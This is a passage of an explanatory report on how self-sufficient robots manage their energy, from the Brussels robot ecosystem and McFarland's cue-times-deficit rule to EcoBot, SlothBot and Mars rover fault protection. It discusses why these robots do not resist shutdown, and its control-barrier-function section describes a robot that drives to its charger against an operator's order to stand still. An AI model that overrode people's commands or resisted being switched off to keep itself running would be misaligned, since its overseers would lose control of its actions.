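On those figures, Atlas would spend little more than 1 per cent of its time refuelling, not counting the walk, while Mod II spent 87 per cent of its running hours charging. Spare batteries charge at the station while the robot works, so a station that keeps one robot going needs enough of them to have a full one ready every four hours. The station also applies the upper level of the threshold rule in place of the robot, stopping the charge when a battery has enough.

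The makers of these machines advertise operation around the clock, but their product pages give no count of successful battery exchanges to compare with Mod I's 25 feeds. When Atlas first appeared in public in January 2026, an engineer was steering it from nearby, as WBUR (2026) reported. Walker S2 has reached customers in larger numbers, and UBTECH (2025) announced in November 2025 that it had begun delivering the first several hundred. Airbus, one of the buyers, described its project as an "early concept testing phase", according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China.

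UBTECH unveiled the Walker S3 on November 29, 2026, and claims that it works eight-hour shifts on two batteries that can be changed in 30 seconds (Faisal, 2026, *UBTech's Walker S3 Humanoid Works Eight-Hour Shifts and Swaps Batteries*). The 30 seconds may refer to a person changing the batteries. According to a press report, not Samsung itself, Samsung may show a humanoid in early 2027 that takes ten minutes to exchange its own batteries (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung's humanoid robot could self-swap its dual batteries*).

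### Why these robots do not resist being switched off

The Hopkins engineers built a robot solely to keep itself running, but they could still put it on a cart while it was recharging. They could also send it commands by radio. One command, in effect "You are hungry", made the robot look for an outlet even when its battery was charged. Another told it to sleep, and the robot could store that command for hours before carrying it out. McConnell says the radio commands were for tests and demonstrations.

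The vacuum robot that Cohen and colleagues describe goes further and can switch itself off. When someone picks it up, its wheels drop and trip a sensor. The robot briefly reverses the wheels and stops them, then switches off if they stay down for longer than a set time. The designers put this response among the safety behaviours, which take priority over cleaning. Boston Dynamics likewise has Atlas pause when a person comes within a certain distance, and lets an operator take over with a tablet or a virtual-reality headset.

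None of this required the designers to overcome a tendency to stay on. Mod I's signals came mostly from microswitches that detected walls, outlets, obstacles and missing floor. It had no signal that someone was about to turn it off, and no output that could have prevented this. The recharging rule also includes nothing about the future or about a flat battery being bad, so it contains no general preference for staying in operation that could apply to off switches.

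Some of the robots' behaviour could still look like resistance. Mod II had a "Rattle-Out" or "Panic" mode, in which it shook itself to get out of a tight corner. Someone holding on to it might well have set this off, but so could a loose cable. The robot once trapped the *Mechanix Illustrated* reporter between a desk and a chair, bumped the reporter's shin a few times and went away. The reporter wrote that it treated people as part of its environment, even those who interrupted it on purpose.

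This explanation applies to the recharging rule, whatever else the robot contains. It covers the whole of Mod I, whose behaviour came from one set of logic circuits. Walker S3 also runs a learned model that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movement, and no one can tell from a battery threshold what such a model responds to.

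## The Brussels robot ecosystem and the choice of when to refuel

A Hopkins robot could take all the power it needed from a wall outlet without competition. In the 1990s the computer scientist Luc Steels and the animal-behaviour researcher David McFarland designed an arena in which robots had to share a limited supply of power. Steels's laboratory at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel built the arena and called it an ecosystem, and Andreas Birk developed it further.

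The robots were small vehicles made of Lego and electronics, with about a dozen sensors and separate speed control for the left and right wheels. They recharged by sliding into a station with a bright light on top. Energy flowed into the arena at a steady rate, but lamps in boxes on the floor drew on the same supply. Steels calls these lamps parasites in *The Origins of Intelligence in Artificial Systems* (1995). When all the lamps were fully lit, they left too little energy for recharging. A robot could dim a lamp for a while by knocking against its box.

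The robots also competed with each other for the charging station, but Steels arranged the arena so that no robot could survive alone. A robot could not knock on boxes while it was in the station, so it depended on others to keep the lamps dim.

### How the robots came to attack the lamps

The Brussels robots' program contained no instruction to fight. Like other behaviour-based programs, it ran several simple behaviours in parallel, and it added up their effects on the wheels. No behaviour outranked another, whereas Walter's tortoises gave obstacle avoidance priority over light.

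*Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots* (Wawerla, 2010) lists six behaviours in Steels's 1994 version: driving forward, backing away after a bump, swerving round nearby obstacles, steering towards the station's light, stopping to charge, and steering towards the lamps.

The rules for stopping at the station and leaving it show how the adding works. The forward rule moves a wheel's speed a tenth of the way toward 150, so it adds 15 when the robot is standing still. The charging rule subtracts 150 times the available energy, a quantity that, as Wawerla notes, Steels did not define precisely. If the wheels cannot run backwards here, the robot stays in the station until the available energy drops below 0.1, then rolls out without needing a module to determine that charging is over. The energy can drop this low because the battery is full or because the lamps have taken too much of the supply.

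Constructor University's *The Robot Ecosystem* explains that the attacks on the lamps came about in a similar way. The lamps' light was modulated, so the robots could tell it from the light on the station. A robot steered towards a lamp, hit its box, backed away because of the bump, and then steered towards the lamp again. It repeated this until the lamp was too dim to attract it. Robots hit a stronger lamp more times, although nobody had programmed the number of hits.

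The designers did program the attraction to the lamps, however, and they wired the boxes so that a knock would release energy. Without that attraction, the robots would not have approached the lamps even while running out of power. The explanation also doesn't involve the robot's own battery. The arena links bumping to energy, much as Walter's hutch linked light to a charger, though to an onlooker the robot looks hungry and seems to be fighting for food.

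### Who dims the lamps

A robot uses its own energy to dim a lamp, but every robot that uses the station benefits. Suppose four robots share the arena, each can spend 3 units of energy to dim a lamp, and each dimmed lamp frees 8 units, which all four share equally. If all four work, each receives 8 units and spends 3, for a net gain of 5. If one stays idle while the other three work, the idle robot has a net gain of 6 and the workers only 3 each. Any robot therefore does better by staying idle, whatever the others do, but if all four stay idle, they gain nothing.

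Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and Birk and Julie Wiernik used it to model the ecosystem. Birk later studied cooperation in groups of up to 25 agents and how trust can evolve among them. In some of this work, an agent could cooperate to any degree instead of choosing only between working and idling.

The original robots did not face this dilemma, because they always steered towards bright lamps and so did their share of the work whether or not it benefited them. The dilemma arises only when learning or evolution can change how much a robot works. A robot's tendency to keep itself charged can then conflict with maintaining the energy supply that all the robots need.

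The laboratory also added a "head", a camera on a motorised mount. The head could see well but could not move to the charging station, so it had to cooperate with the mobile robots. Steels also reports an experiment in which initially identical agents developed different behaviour and ended up in different roles because they shared the station.

### Learning from the battery

Steels also tried to have a robot learn when to use each behaviour. He saw self-maintenance as central to intelligence, and in *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?* (1995) he relates intelligence to whether a system's behaviour helps to maintain the system.

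In *Discovering the competitors* (1996), he modelled the arena, and a robot had to discover that it needed to combat the lamps to stay viable. Wawerla describes the learning method used in a related version. The simulated robot could already move forward, line up with the station and line up with a lamp, but it had no rule for when to do each. It could sense its battery level and whether it was touching the station.

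The program picked a sensor and a behaviour at random and tried out couplings between them. A coupling might strengthen the pull towards the station as the battery fell, which would amount to a simple form of hunger. After a short trial, the program calculated the midpoint between the highest and lowest battery levels it had recorded, and kept the coupling only if that midpoint was higher than before. The robot began in a small arena, where it was likely to hit the station by chance and the few lamps recovered slowly. Conditions became harder over time.

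The midpoint is a crude measure of safety. A coupling that let the charge vary between 20 and 100 per cent would score 60, while one that kept it between 50 and 68 per cent would score 59. The program would rank the first higher, although it brings the robot much closer to running out.

Birk also objected that the highest and lowest levels emerge only over a long trial, which is too slow for a robot in immediate danger, and that what the robot learns depends on how long the trial lasts. Birk therefore added a faster signal based on changes in power consumption. When a robot pushes against a wall, its motors draw more current, and the program treats the rise as bad. When it touches the charging station, its battery has to supply less current, and the program treats the fall as good.

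The fast signal would not be enough by itself, because driving off to work also uses more power than standing still. Birk combined it with the slower measure, which covers whole cycles of work and recovery. Wawerla complains that Birk gave no performance results and may never have tested the system. Birk did describe a physical robot that learned to avoid obstacles by touch and infrared and to recharge by steering towards the light, but how reliably it did so is less clear.

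Both learning methods score the robot on its energy. A robot that learns to recharge this way has a self-maintenance drive because its designers trained for one, so these experiments cannot show whether such a drive would appear in a robot scored only on some other task.

### The basic cycle

McFarland and Emmet Spier treated refuelling as a choice between two uses of a robot's time. They described a basic cycle of working, finding fuel and refuelling. In their account, the robot earns money for its owner when it works and may have to pay for its energy.

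A graph of the cycle has charge on one axis and money on the other. Work moves the robot towards more money and less charge. While the robot searches for fuel, its charge falls and its money stays the same. Refuelling restores the charge, and costs money if the energy is not free. What McFarland called a lethal boundary surrounds the graph and corresponds to the limits on Ashby's essential variables.

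A robot may not finish a cycle in the same state it started in. If it uses 60 units of charge in each cycle and regains only 55, it loses 50 units in ten cycles and eventually reaches the boundary, even though each cycle looks normal. Its money can increase from cycle to cycle without harm. Wawerla points out that McFarland and Spier's cycle omits the trip from the charger back to work, and adds it because a robot earns nothing and gains no charge on the way.

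### Cue and deficit

McFarland and Spier multiplied a cue by a deficit to decide when a robot should stop working and refuel. The cue is how near a resource seems to be, and the deficit is how far the robot's store of it has fallen. The robot works if this product is larger for work than for energy, and otherwise it refuels.

The multiplication comes from an analysis that Richard Sibly and McFarland published in 1976. They assumed that a deficit d does harm equal to d², so a large deficit is much more urgent than a small one. An action reduces the deficit at a rate r × k, where r is the availability of the resource and k is how fast the agent can take it in. For example, k is higher for soup eaten with a spoon than with chopsticks. The harm falls at a rate of 2 × d × r × k, so to reduce the total harm as fast as possible, an agent should choose the resource with the largest d × r × k. McFarland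 and Spier later combined r and k into the cue.

Suppose cues and deficits both run from 0 to 1. A robot at its work site has a work cue of 1 and a work deficit of 0.2, so the pull towards work is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. If the charger is far away, with a cue of 0.25, the robot leaves when its energy deficit passes 0.8, at 20 per cent charge. If the charger is close, with a cue of 0.8, it leaves when the deficit passes 0.25, at 75 per cent charge. Recharging early because a charger is near is a form of opportunism.

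The same rule makes the robot persist. As it drives to the distant charger, the energy cue rises and the work cue falls, so it does not turn back halfway. At the charger the energy cue is 1 and the work cue only 0.25. If the work deficit has grown to 0.6, the pull towards work is 0.15, and the robot charges until its energy deficit drops below that, at 85 per cent charge. It therefore goes to the charger at 20 per cent and leaves at 85, without anyone having to set those two levels as a threshold rule would require.

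A serious weakness of the rule is that the cue makes a robot leave later when its charger is far away, even though a longer trip requires a bigger reserve. In the example, the robot sets off with 75 per cent charge for a nearby charger and 20 per cent for a distant one. With a fixed threshold, it would leave at the same charge whatever the distance.

The problem is worst when the robot cannot sense a charger. The energy cue is then zero, and no deficit, however large, will make the robot look for one. Spier dealt with this by adding an "ambient cue", a minimum value that represents the expectation that there is a charger somewhere. With a value of 0.1, even an empty battery produces a pull of only 0.1, so the robot in the example would keep working until it ran out of power. With a value of 0.25, it would start searching at 20 per cent charge. As long as the pull towards work stays the same,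 the ambient cue acts as a fixed threshold.

### How the rule did against others

McFarland and Spier programmed real robots with the cue times deficit rule, but made their fullest comparison in simulation, where agents needed two resources. The experimenters varied how far the agents could sense and how the resources were spread out. Wawerla summarises the results.

| Rule | What the agent does | How well it did |
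|---|---|---|
| Cue times deficit | Chooses the resource with the larger product | Very well in every environment |
| Nearest | Consumes whatever is closest | Remarkably well for such a simple rule |
| Greatest need | Goes for the resource with the larger deficit, and searches if it is out of sight | Poorly |
| Lowest cost | Predicts both deficits after the trip, squares and adds them, and picks the lower total | Poorly |
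| Lowest cost or nearest | As above, but takes the closest resource if the one it needs is out of sight | About as well as cue times deficit |

McFarland and Spier found that another rule outperformed theirs in only one environment, which had 20 scattered resources and agents that could not sense far. That rule used lowest cost but fell back on the nearest resource.

The comparison suggests that opportunism explains much of the successful rules' performance. All three let an agent take nearby resources, and adding this option to the lowest-cost rule turned it from a poor performer into a good one. More elaborate prediction of future deficits did not help an agent that went looking for one resource while ignoring another beside it.

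This result may not carry over to a robot with a single charger and a job to do. Taking the nearest resource works when there are many resources and both kinds are useful. Wawerla and Vaughan also object that the cue times deficit rule reacts only to the present situation and ignores what the robot loses by switching between activities.

### What early refuelling costs

Invented numbers make it easiest to see what a robot loses by switching between work and charging. The robot has 7,200 joules of usable charge and uses 2 watts whenever it is away from the charger. At the charger it gains a net 10 watts, and each cycle includes 300 seconds of travel.

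If the robot returns only when its battery is empty, it has 3,600 seconds away from the charger. Travel takes 300 of them, which leaves 3,300 for work. Recharging takes another 720 seconds, so the robot works for 76 per cent of each 4,320-second cycle. If it returns at half charge, it has 1,800 seconds away from the charger, 1,500 of them for work, and recharging takes 360. It then works for 69 per cent of each 2,160-second cycle.

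The general formula for the share of time spent working is

c / (p + c) × (1 − pT / E),

where p is the drain, c is the net charging rate, T is the travel time per cycle and E is the charge used in each cycle. The first part is 83 per cent here and doesn't depend on when the robot refuels. It takes the same amount of charging to replace a joule whether the robot does so early or late. The second part is the loss from travel, which grows as the robot uses less charge per cycle, because it makes the same trip more often.

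The robot that refuels early loses that work, but it arrives at the charger with 3,600 joules left, so it could drive for another half an hour if something blocked the way. The other robot arrives with no energy left, so any delay on the way would strand it.

Suppose a stranded robot waits four hours for rescue, and returning at half charge always prevents stranding. Early refuelling then gives more working time if the robot would otherwise get stranded on more than 3 per cent of its trips. If strandings are rarer, running the battery down gives more working time, though it may still be a bad idea if a stranded robot blocks a corridor or gets damaged.

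A much smaller reserve may be enough. A robot that arrives with 600 joules can cope with a five-minute delay and still works almost 76 per cent of the time. Keeping this reserve reduces working time by less than one percentage point, compared with seven for the half-full battery. An energy constraint that always leaves enough charge for the trip home is meant to maintain this kind of reserve.

### Choosing the moment by foraging theory

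Wawerla and Vaughan took a different idea from biology, the rate-maximising forager. In foraging theory, such an animal chooses food by how much energy it gains per unit of time, including the time spent reaching and handling the food. A robot can compare opportunities to recharge in the same way.

In their surveying task, a simulated robot had to visit a series of sites in a fixed order, like a boat that samples the water at different points in a lake. There was one charging station. The robot also had solar cells, which it could use anywhere, but only while standing still. Before each leg, it could go straight to the next site or detour to the charger.

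For a detour, the robot calculates the charge it will gain at the station, subtracts the extra charge it will use to get there, and divides by the total time. It adds any solar charging it will need. It then repeats the calculation for later legs, up to the point where its battery would be empty, and recharges now only if no later opportunity offers a better rate.

Suppose the robot draws 2 amperes while driving and the station supplies 4. A detour now would take 100 seconds of extra driving and 1,000 seconds of charging, for an average gain of about 3.5 amperes. If the robot waited for two more sites, the detour would take 400 seconds and the charging 1,500, for an average gain of about 2.7 amperes. The robot should recharge now, even though its battery is far from empty. Like cue times deficit, this method takes advantage of a nearby charger, but it also compares charging now with charging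 later.

In an example with five sites, Wawerla found that a robot using a fixed threshold took 6,955 seconds to complete the route, because it went to the charger five times. With a threshold that adjusted to the distance of the next site, the robot took 5,742 seconds. With the foraging method, it took 4,544 seconds, only 98 more than the best possible plan.

Wawerla then ran 83,300 trials on routes of 20 sites. Compared with the best plan, the foraging method lost on average about a twentieth as much time as the adjustable threshold and about an eightieth as much as the fixed threshold. Finding the best plan means checking every combination of direct trips and detours, and the number of combinations doubles with each added site. This was impossible for routes of 1,000 sites, so Wawerla compared the three practical methods with each other. The foraging method did 14 per cent better than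 the adjustable threshold and 55 per cent better than the fixed one.

The method needs estimates of how much energy each leg of a trip will take. When Wawerla added errors of up to 70 per cent to these estimates, the foraging method lost more time but still did much better than the thresholds. However, a robot with an empty battery could wait in the sun until its solar cells had collected enough charge to go on. The trials therefore measured lost time and not the risk of being stranded, which is the main reason to refuel early.

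The choice of when to refuel also depends on the value of the work. Wawerla and Vaughan modelled an office robot with no solar cells, whose work fell in value by 0.03 per cent per second. The model put the best charging time at 1,219 seconds, about a quarter of the time a full charge takes. In simulation the best time was 1,170 seconds. The simulated robot needed a little spare charge because its travel time varied by up to six seconds.

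### How much the robot has to decide for itself

McFarland held that a self-sufficient robot needs some autonomy in choosing when to work and when to refuel. By autonomy he meant that an outsider cannot learn enough about the agent's motivation and reasoning to control it. The right moment to refuel depends on the robot's charge, its distance from the charger and the work that remains, which all change while it operates. An owner who doesn't know these things and orders the robot to keep working will sometimes leave it stranded.

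Wawerla thinks autonomy depends on self-sufficiency more than the reverse. A robot that relies on a person for fuel is under that person's control, so it cannot be highly autonomous. But a self-sufficient robot can have very little autonomy. The Mars Exploration Rovers, for example, ran on solar energy but moved only when mission control told them to.

The rovers are a good counterexample to the claim that every self-sufficient robot needs autonomy, but they had an easier problem than the Brussels robots. They ran on sunlight, so they did not have to leave their work to find a charger. McFarland's claim is more convincing for a robot that has to travel to get its energy and whose owner cannot monitor its battery from minute to minute.

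Even such a robot needs less autonomy than McFarland's definition suggests. Wawerla's robot chooses when to recharge without help, but anyone with the same readings and formula can predict its choice.

Kelly, Holland and colleagues (1999) argue in *Artificial Autonomy in the Natural World* that most mobile robots still need people to supply them with energy, information or both. The team, which included McFarland, planned a robot that would get its own fuel by hunting slugs on farmland.

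The owner can still decide what the robot is for and how much its work is worth. Wawerla and Vaughan point out that an owner can adjust a robot's behaviour by changing only how fast the value of its work falls. Rolf Pfeifer's simulated version of Toda's Fungus Eater gave the owner cruder control, since the robot faced "unemployment" if it collected ore too slowly.

These settings can also cause a robot to fail. In the cue-and-deficit example, if the owner doubles the weight on work, its pull rises to 0.4. The distant charger's pull can never exceed 0.25, so the robot works until its battery is empty. An owner who wants to be sure the robot recharges has to limit the pull of work.

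Cue times deficit and the foraging method, like the threshold rule, do not depend on whether someone is about to switch the robot off.

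## Robots that live on gathered energy: EcoBot and SlothBot

Unlike the Brussels robots, which took their energy from a station that people kept supplied, the slug-hunting robot that Kelly, Holland and colleagues planned would have had to catch its own fuel. Researchers in Bristol had a prototype, SlugBot, by 2000. According to edie's *sugar and slugs power robot fuel cells*, it was supposed to deliver slugs to a separate digester, which would turn them into biogas for a fuel cell. The fuel cell would charge a battery pack, and the robot would return to the pack when its own power ran low.

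According to The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot*, SlugBot's arm could find and catch slugs, but its fuel system could never have produced enough energy to run the robot. The project might have ended there if a team member had not read a paper about microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria produce an electric current as they feed. The team then built three robots that carried these cells, EcoBot I to III.

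### Electricity from bacteria

A microbial fuel cell has two compartments, each with an electrode. In the first, bacteria break down food in an oxygen-free liquid. They use most of the energy to stay alive, but some of the electrons they release reach the electrode. These electrons flow through an external circuit to the second electrode and can power a motor or a radio on the way. Hydrogen ions cross a membrane into the second compartment, where they combine with the electrons and with oxygen from the air to form water.

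The cells produce very little power. In *Energetically Autonomous Robots*, Ieropoulos, Melhuish and Greenman report an average of 0.7 volts for a disconnected cell, and their measurements under load come to tens of microwatts. Eight cells at 25 microwatts each would supply 200 microwatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of what a vacuum robot's dock can deliver.

One reason is that the bacteria keep most of the energy. Another is that the electrons have to get from inside the bacteria to the electrode. EcoBot I used *E. coli*, which needs an added chemical, called a mediator, to carry the electrons, and the mediator breaks down after three or four weeks. Some other species attach themselves to the electrode and pass electrons to it directly, but only a single layer of them can do so. Giving the bacteria more food may not help either, since Ieropoulos and colleagues found that too much could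 inhibit them.

### Waiting for enough charge

EcoBot I ran on sugar. Instead of a battery, it stored charge in capacitors, which can fill slowly and discharge quickly. It needed about 30 seconds of charging for 2 seconds of movement, according to IAS Laboratory's *EcoBot I*. An earlier food-powered robot, Wilkinson's Gastronome, charged batteries for 18 hours and then ran along fixed tracks for 15 minutes.

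EcoBot II, described in *Artificial symbiosis* by Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues, ran on dead flies. Each of its eight fuel cells contained bacteria from sewage sludge and one fly. The robot stayed idle until its stored charge reached a preset level, then used the charge to move towards a light, measure the temperature and send the reading by radio.

The delay lets the robot store enough energy to move. If eight cells supply 200 microwatts for 14 minutes, they deliver about 0.17 joules. Released over two and a half seconds, that is about 0.07 watts, more than 300 times the power of the cells, ignoring losses.

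Before each run, the experimenters drained the cells for about a day so that the flies would be the only significant energy source. In three short runs, EcoBot II moved for two or three seconds about every 14 minutes and advanced two or three centimetres each time. It took six hours on average to cover 50 centimetres. In longer runs, again with one fly per cell, it operated for 11 days on average and 12 at most, and covered about 2 metres.

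At the speed of the short runs, the robot would have covered about 22 metres in 11 days. Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues report in a journal paper on the robot that it acted about every 14 minutes in the endurance tests. The distance it actually covered suggests that the pauses became longer or the movements much shorter, presumably as the flies ran out.

EcoBot II can act again once its charge rises to a preset level, whereas the Hopkins robots searched for an outlet when their charge fell to a threshold. If EcoBot II's cells supplied half as much current, it would wait at least twice as long between movements because its charge would take longer to reach that level. The circuit makes no decision about survival, although someone watching might think the robot was saving its strength.

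EcoBot II didn't have a self-maintenance drive, because nothing it did brought in more energy. It moved towards a lamp, but the lamp didn't power it. It wasn't self-sufficient either, because people supplied the flies and, for the first five days of the long runs, moistened the electrodes by hand once a day.

EcoBot III could feed itself. Popular Science's *Self-Sustaining Robot Equipped with New Artificial Gut Eats, and Excretes* (2010) describes how the robot, which had 48 cells in two tiers, moved to a dispenser to collect partly processed sewage. It also took in water, and every 24 hours it emptied its artificial gut into a waste chamber. Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues report that it ran for seven days before a mechanical failure required human help.

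That is much longer than Mod I's 21 hours in the Hopkins corridors, though EcoBot III's journey was far simpler and people still had to stock the dispenser. The laboratory also tested other foods in its fuel cells, such as rotten fruit, grass clippings and prawn shells, according to CORDIS's *waste powers autonomous robots*. A robot that had to find and collect such food outdoors would have faced the same problem that SlugBot's arm was built to solve, with only microwatts to run the arm.

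### Keeping enough charge to get home

A robot with a full battery doesn't have to wait before each action, so it can travel too far from its charger. Magnus Egerstedt and colleagues at Georgia Tech developed an approach called robot ecology that prevents this by limiting what the robot may do. *Robot ecology* (2018) calls these limits "survival constraints". Egerstedt's book *Robot Ecology* draws on the ecological idea that the constraints of an organism's habitat make its behaviour richer.

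The mathematical tool is a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the robot is safe and reaches zero at the limit of safety. In the 1940s the mathematician Mitio Nagumo worked out that a system stays inside such a limit as long as h is not falling when it reaches zero. The newer method, which *Control Barrier Functions* surveys, also limits how fast h may fall before it reaches zero, as in Notomista and Egerstedt's controller.

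In that controller, h depended only on the charge. *Control Barrier Functions* also subtracts the energy the robot needs to reach a charger. If that energy is proportional to distance,

h = E − E_min − k d,

where E is the charge, E_min is the minimum charge, d is the distance to the charger and k is the energy reserved for each metre. The controller then applies the same condition as before,

dh/dt ≥ −a h,

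with a as the positive constant, and otherwise follows the task as closely as it can.

Suppose the robot has 40 units of charge, a minimum of 10, and a charger 10 metres away, and reserves 2 units per metre. Then h is 40 − 10 − 20 = 10. The battery drains at 1 unit per second, and a is 0.2 per second. If the robot moves away from the charger at v metres per second, h falls by 1 + 2v per second. The largest fall allowed is a × h = 0.2 × 10 = 2 per second, so v can be at most 0.5. The robot therefore moves away at 0.5 metres per second if the task calls for 0.8, and at 0.3 if the task calls for 0.3.

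The limit becomes stricter as h falls:

| h | What the constraint requires |
|---|---|
| 10 | Move away at no more than 0.5 metres per second |
| 5 | Get no further from the charger |
| 2 | Approach the charger at 0.3 metres per second or faster |
| 0 | Approach the charger at 0.5 metres per second or faster |

When this robot returns to its charger depends on both its battery level and its distance from the charger. With 20 units of charge, it could keep working 2 metres away, where h is 6, but at 5 metres h is zero and it must already be heading back. By contrast, a robot using the cue times deficit rule left later when its charger was far away.

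### When the constraint can be met

The robot in the example can always obey the constraint if it starts with h at zero or above, has a clear path to a working charger and can drive at 0.5 metres per second. At that speed, driving a metre takes two seconds and uses 2 units of charge, which is exactly the amount reserved. A robot with a top speed of 0.4 metres per second would use 2.5 units per metre and arrive with less than the minimum charge.

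Underestimating the drain has a similar effect. Suppose the battery actually loses 1.5 units per second and the robot cannot exceed 0.5 metres per second. If the robot turns back when h is zero, 10 metres away with 30 units left, the trip uses all 30. Notomista and Egerstedt prevent this by assuming a worst-case drain, but the robot then usually returns earlier than necessary.

A blocked path can change h instantly. If someone closes a door and the way back grows from 10 metres to 18, h drops from 10 to −6. The robot can still get back, because the trip uses 36 of its 40 units, but it arrives below its minimum. If the way back were 25 metres, the robot would need 50 units and run out before it arrived. *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions* (2023) measures the energy needed along a path back to the station, which allows for known obstacles. However, its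 analysis assumes that the path does not change while the robot follows it.

The method can correct a small error, because the same condition requires h to rise when it is negative. At −5, the robot in the example must approach the charger at 1 metre per second or faster, so the correction works only if its motors can reach that speed. The correction also requires more speed when the robot has less charge than planned.

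### A limit with no reward for extra charge

Above the limit, the constraint does not push the robot to gather more charge. If h is 10 and the task calls for moving away at 0.3 metres per second, the robot does so as if the constraint did not exist. A robot designed to maximise its charge would stay at the charger until the battery was full, and its goal would favour returning as soon as it had used any. A reward based on a set point, as in some learning robots, also favours one charge level over those around it.

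Because extra charge makes no difference, the robot in the example could leave the charger as soon as its charge passed 15 units, and it would soon have to come back. Notomista and Egerstedt therefore added a separate term that makes a robot charge fully once it has started. In their simulation, a robot without this term visited charging areas more often and deviated more from its assigned movements. A threshold rule also wastes travel if the gap between its two levels is narrow.

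They also tested the method on seven small wheeled robots that spread out to monitor a 4.5 by 3.5 metre arena with wireless chargers along one edge. The measured battery levels stayed within the set limits. The robots covered the arena less well while some were charging.

A constraint that requires little of a robot can still take priority over all its other tasks. *Control Barrier Functions* describes a test with six robots and simulated batteries in which the controller could relax the monitoring task when it conflicted with staying charged, but could not relax the energy constraint to allow more monitoring.

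This ordering can also affect a person's commands. Suppose an operator tells the robot in the example to stand still, and the software treats this as a task with a desired speed of zero. The robot stays still while h is above 5. Below that, standing still would violate the energy constraint, so the robot drives towards its charger despite the command. This happens because the command enters the calculation at a point where the constraint can change it. The robot has no model of the operator and no goal of avoiding shutdown. A reliable override has to act after that calculation, for example by cutting power to the motors.

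### SlothBot outdoors

Egerstedt's group also built SlothBot, a robot for long periods outdoors. Egerstedt had seen two-toed sloths creeping along wires at a vineyard in Costa Rica, and concluded that moving slowly would suit a robot that had to stay in place for months. SlothBot is about three feet long, hangs from a cable and carries solar panels. In June 2020 the group installed it on a 100-foot cable in the Atlanta Botanical Garden to record temperature, weather and carbon dioxide, according to Georgia Tech's *‘SlothBot in the Garden’ Demonstrates Hyper-Efficient Conservation Robot*.

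Before that, the robot had spent two months outdoors, starting in April. According to Notomista (2020), in *Long-Duration Robot Autonomy*, the robot's battery lasts about two days even if the motors never run, so it could not have run that long on one charge. In one week in April, the solar panels recharged the battery three times. The results are measurements of battery voltage and current, which are good evidence that the panels could recharge the robot outdoors but do not separate the benefit of moving along the cable from the benefit of simply hanging in the sun.

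Notomista gave SlothBot three modes, with fixed rules for switching between them, instead of using the energy constraint to manage its operation, because the constraint works only if some available movement will keep the robot charged. In bad weather there may be no sunlight anywhere on the cable, and the controller's calculation then has no solution.

In the first mode, SlothBot monitors its surroundings. After a set time, it sleeps if its charge is adequate or shuts down if its charge is low. It starts up again only when the panels have raised the charge to a higher level, so this is another threshold rule with two levels. During shutdown, its main computer, environmental sensors and motors are off. A small controller stays on to check the battery, drawing 80 milliamperes compared with the main computer's 500.

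SlothBot therefore responds to a failing energy supply by switching most of itself off. This does little harm because the robot can hang on its cable until the weather improves, which a drone in flight could not do.

SlothBot does not search for light in any of its three modes, and its motors are off after a low-battery shutdown, although Georgia Tech said that it would find sunlight when its batteries needed recharging. *RaccoonBot* (Mendez-Flores, Pourshahidi and Egerstedt, 2025) describes a later wire-climbing robot, from Egerstedt's new group at the University of California, Irvine, that does search. It looks for a better position when its solar panel's output falls more than 20 per cent below the best value it has stored, but stays where it is if the panel produces almost nothing.

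RaccoonBot first takes large steps along the wire and compares the power at each stop, then takes smaller steps around the best place. Over five searches, 25 minutes apart, the best position moved irregularly as the trees' shadows changed. In McFarland's terms, the search rule responds to a cue, the panel's output, but not to a deficit in the battery's charge. The searches covered only about two hours, too short a time to establish that the robot could run on sunlight for a season.

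RaccoonBot also has passive protection. Its motor turns the wheels through a worm gear, which the wheels cannot turn themselves. If the power fails, the gear locks and the robot stays in place, even on a slope. Like Ashby's tortoise shell, the gear works without a sensor or a decision.

### Robots that replace their own parts

A robot needs more than energy to keep working, because its parts wear out and break. Engineers at Columbia University have built robots from modules called Truss Links, which can join into larger structures. *Robot Metabolism* (2024) describes how these structures can grow by adding loose links or parts of other machines. One pyramid-shaped robot dropped a dead link, picked up another and fitted it in the gap. Other structures recovered their shape after an impact broke them apart.

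In every physical experiment, a person controlled the links from a keyboard, either with direct commands or by starting prewritten scripts that did not adjust to sensor readings. The trials are evidence that the hardware can exchange parts, but the operator supplied everything that would count as a self-maintenance drive, from noticing that a link was dead to starting the replacement.

*Robot Metabolism* suggests that such machines could one day form "self-sustaining robot ecologies" if they had a continued supply of robot material. They would also need an energy supply and the ability to detect their own faults and find suitable parts. People could limit their growth by limiting the supply of links, much as the food in EcoBot's cells limited how often it could move.

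## Mars rovers: self-protection under human command

Like SlothBot, NASA's Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity ran on sunlight and turned off most of their electronics when their charge was low. But nobody could walk over and restart them. Both landed in January 2004 for missions of about 90 days, and engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) sent each one a list of activities. According to *Mars exploration rovers surface fault protection* (Neilson, 2005), the rovers' need to recharge by day to survive the night influenced the design of their fault protection.

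### A safe state in which people can give commands

Fault protection is the hardware, software and procedures that detect and respond to spacecraft faults. NASA's *Fault Protection* (1995), a pre-rover guide to JPL's practice, reserves automatic responses for faults that people on the ground cannot practically handle or that need action within two weeks. Outside critical events, the spacecraft only has to reach a safe state in which it can receive commands, and stay there for about two weeks. People then diagnose the fault and return the spacecraft to work.

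Engineers call the general response "safing" and the resulting state "safe mode". The spacecraft cancels its planned activities and turns off equipment it does not need. If it cannot meet all its requirements at once, it puts protecting the hardware first, then receiving commands, then sending data. *Death-Defying Mars Rovers* reports that Steve Squyres, the rovers' chief scientist, described an extreme case during a dust storm in 2007. Opportunity would send no data and sleep day and night, waking briefly each day to listen for commands.

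During a critical event, such as entering orbit, this order changes, and the mission ranks above the spacecraft's self-protection. The spacecraft has to complete the event even at some risk to itself, because failure could end the mission.

The table lists three faults that engineers prepared for when Opportunity lost power in 2018. It draws on JPL's *Six Things About Opportunity's Recovery Efforts* (2018) and *Opportunity Hunkers Down During Dust Storm* (2018), and on a GeekWire report.

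| Fault | What triggers it | What the rover does |
|---|---|---|
| Low power | The batteries fall below 24 volts | Turns off everything except a clock, which wakes the computer to check the charge; sleeps again if it is too low |
| Clock | The rover loses track of the time | Estimates the time from clues such as increasing sunlight; checks conditions every four hours |
| Lost contact | No command arrives for a long time | Checks its radio equipment and tries other ways to communicate with Earth |

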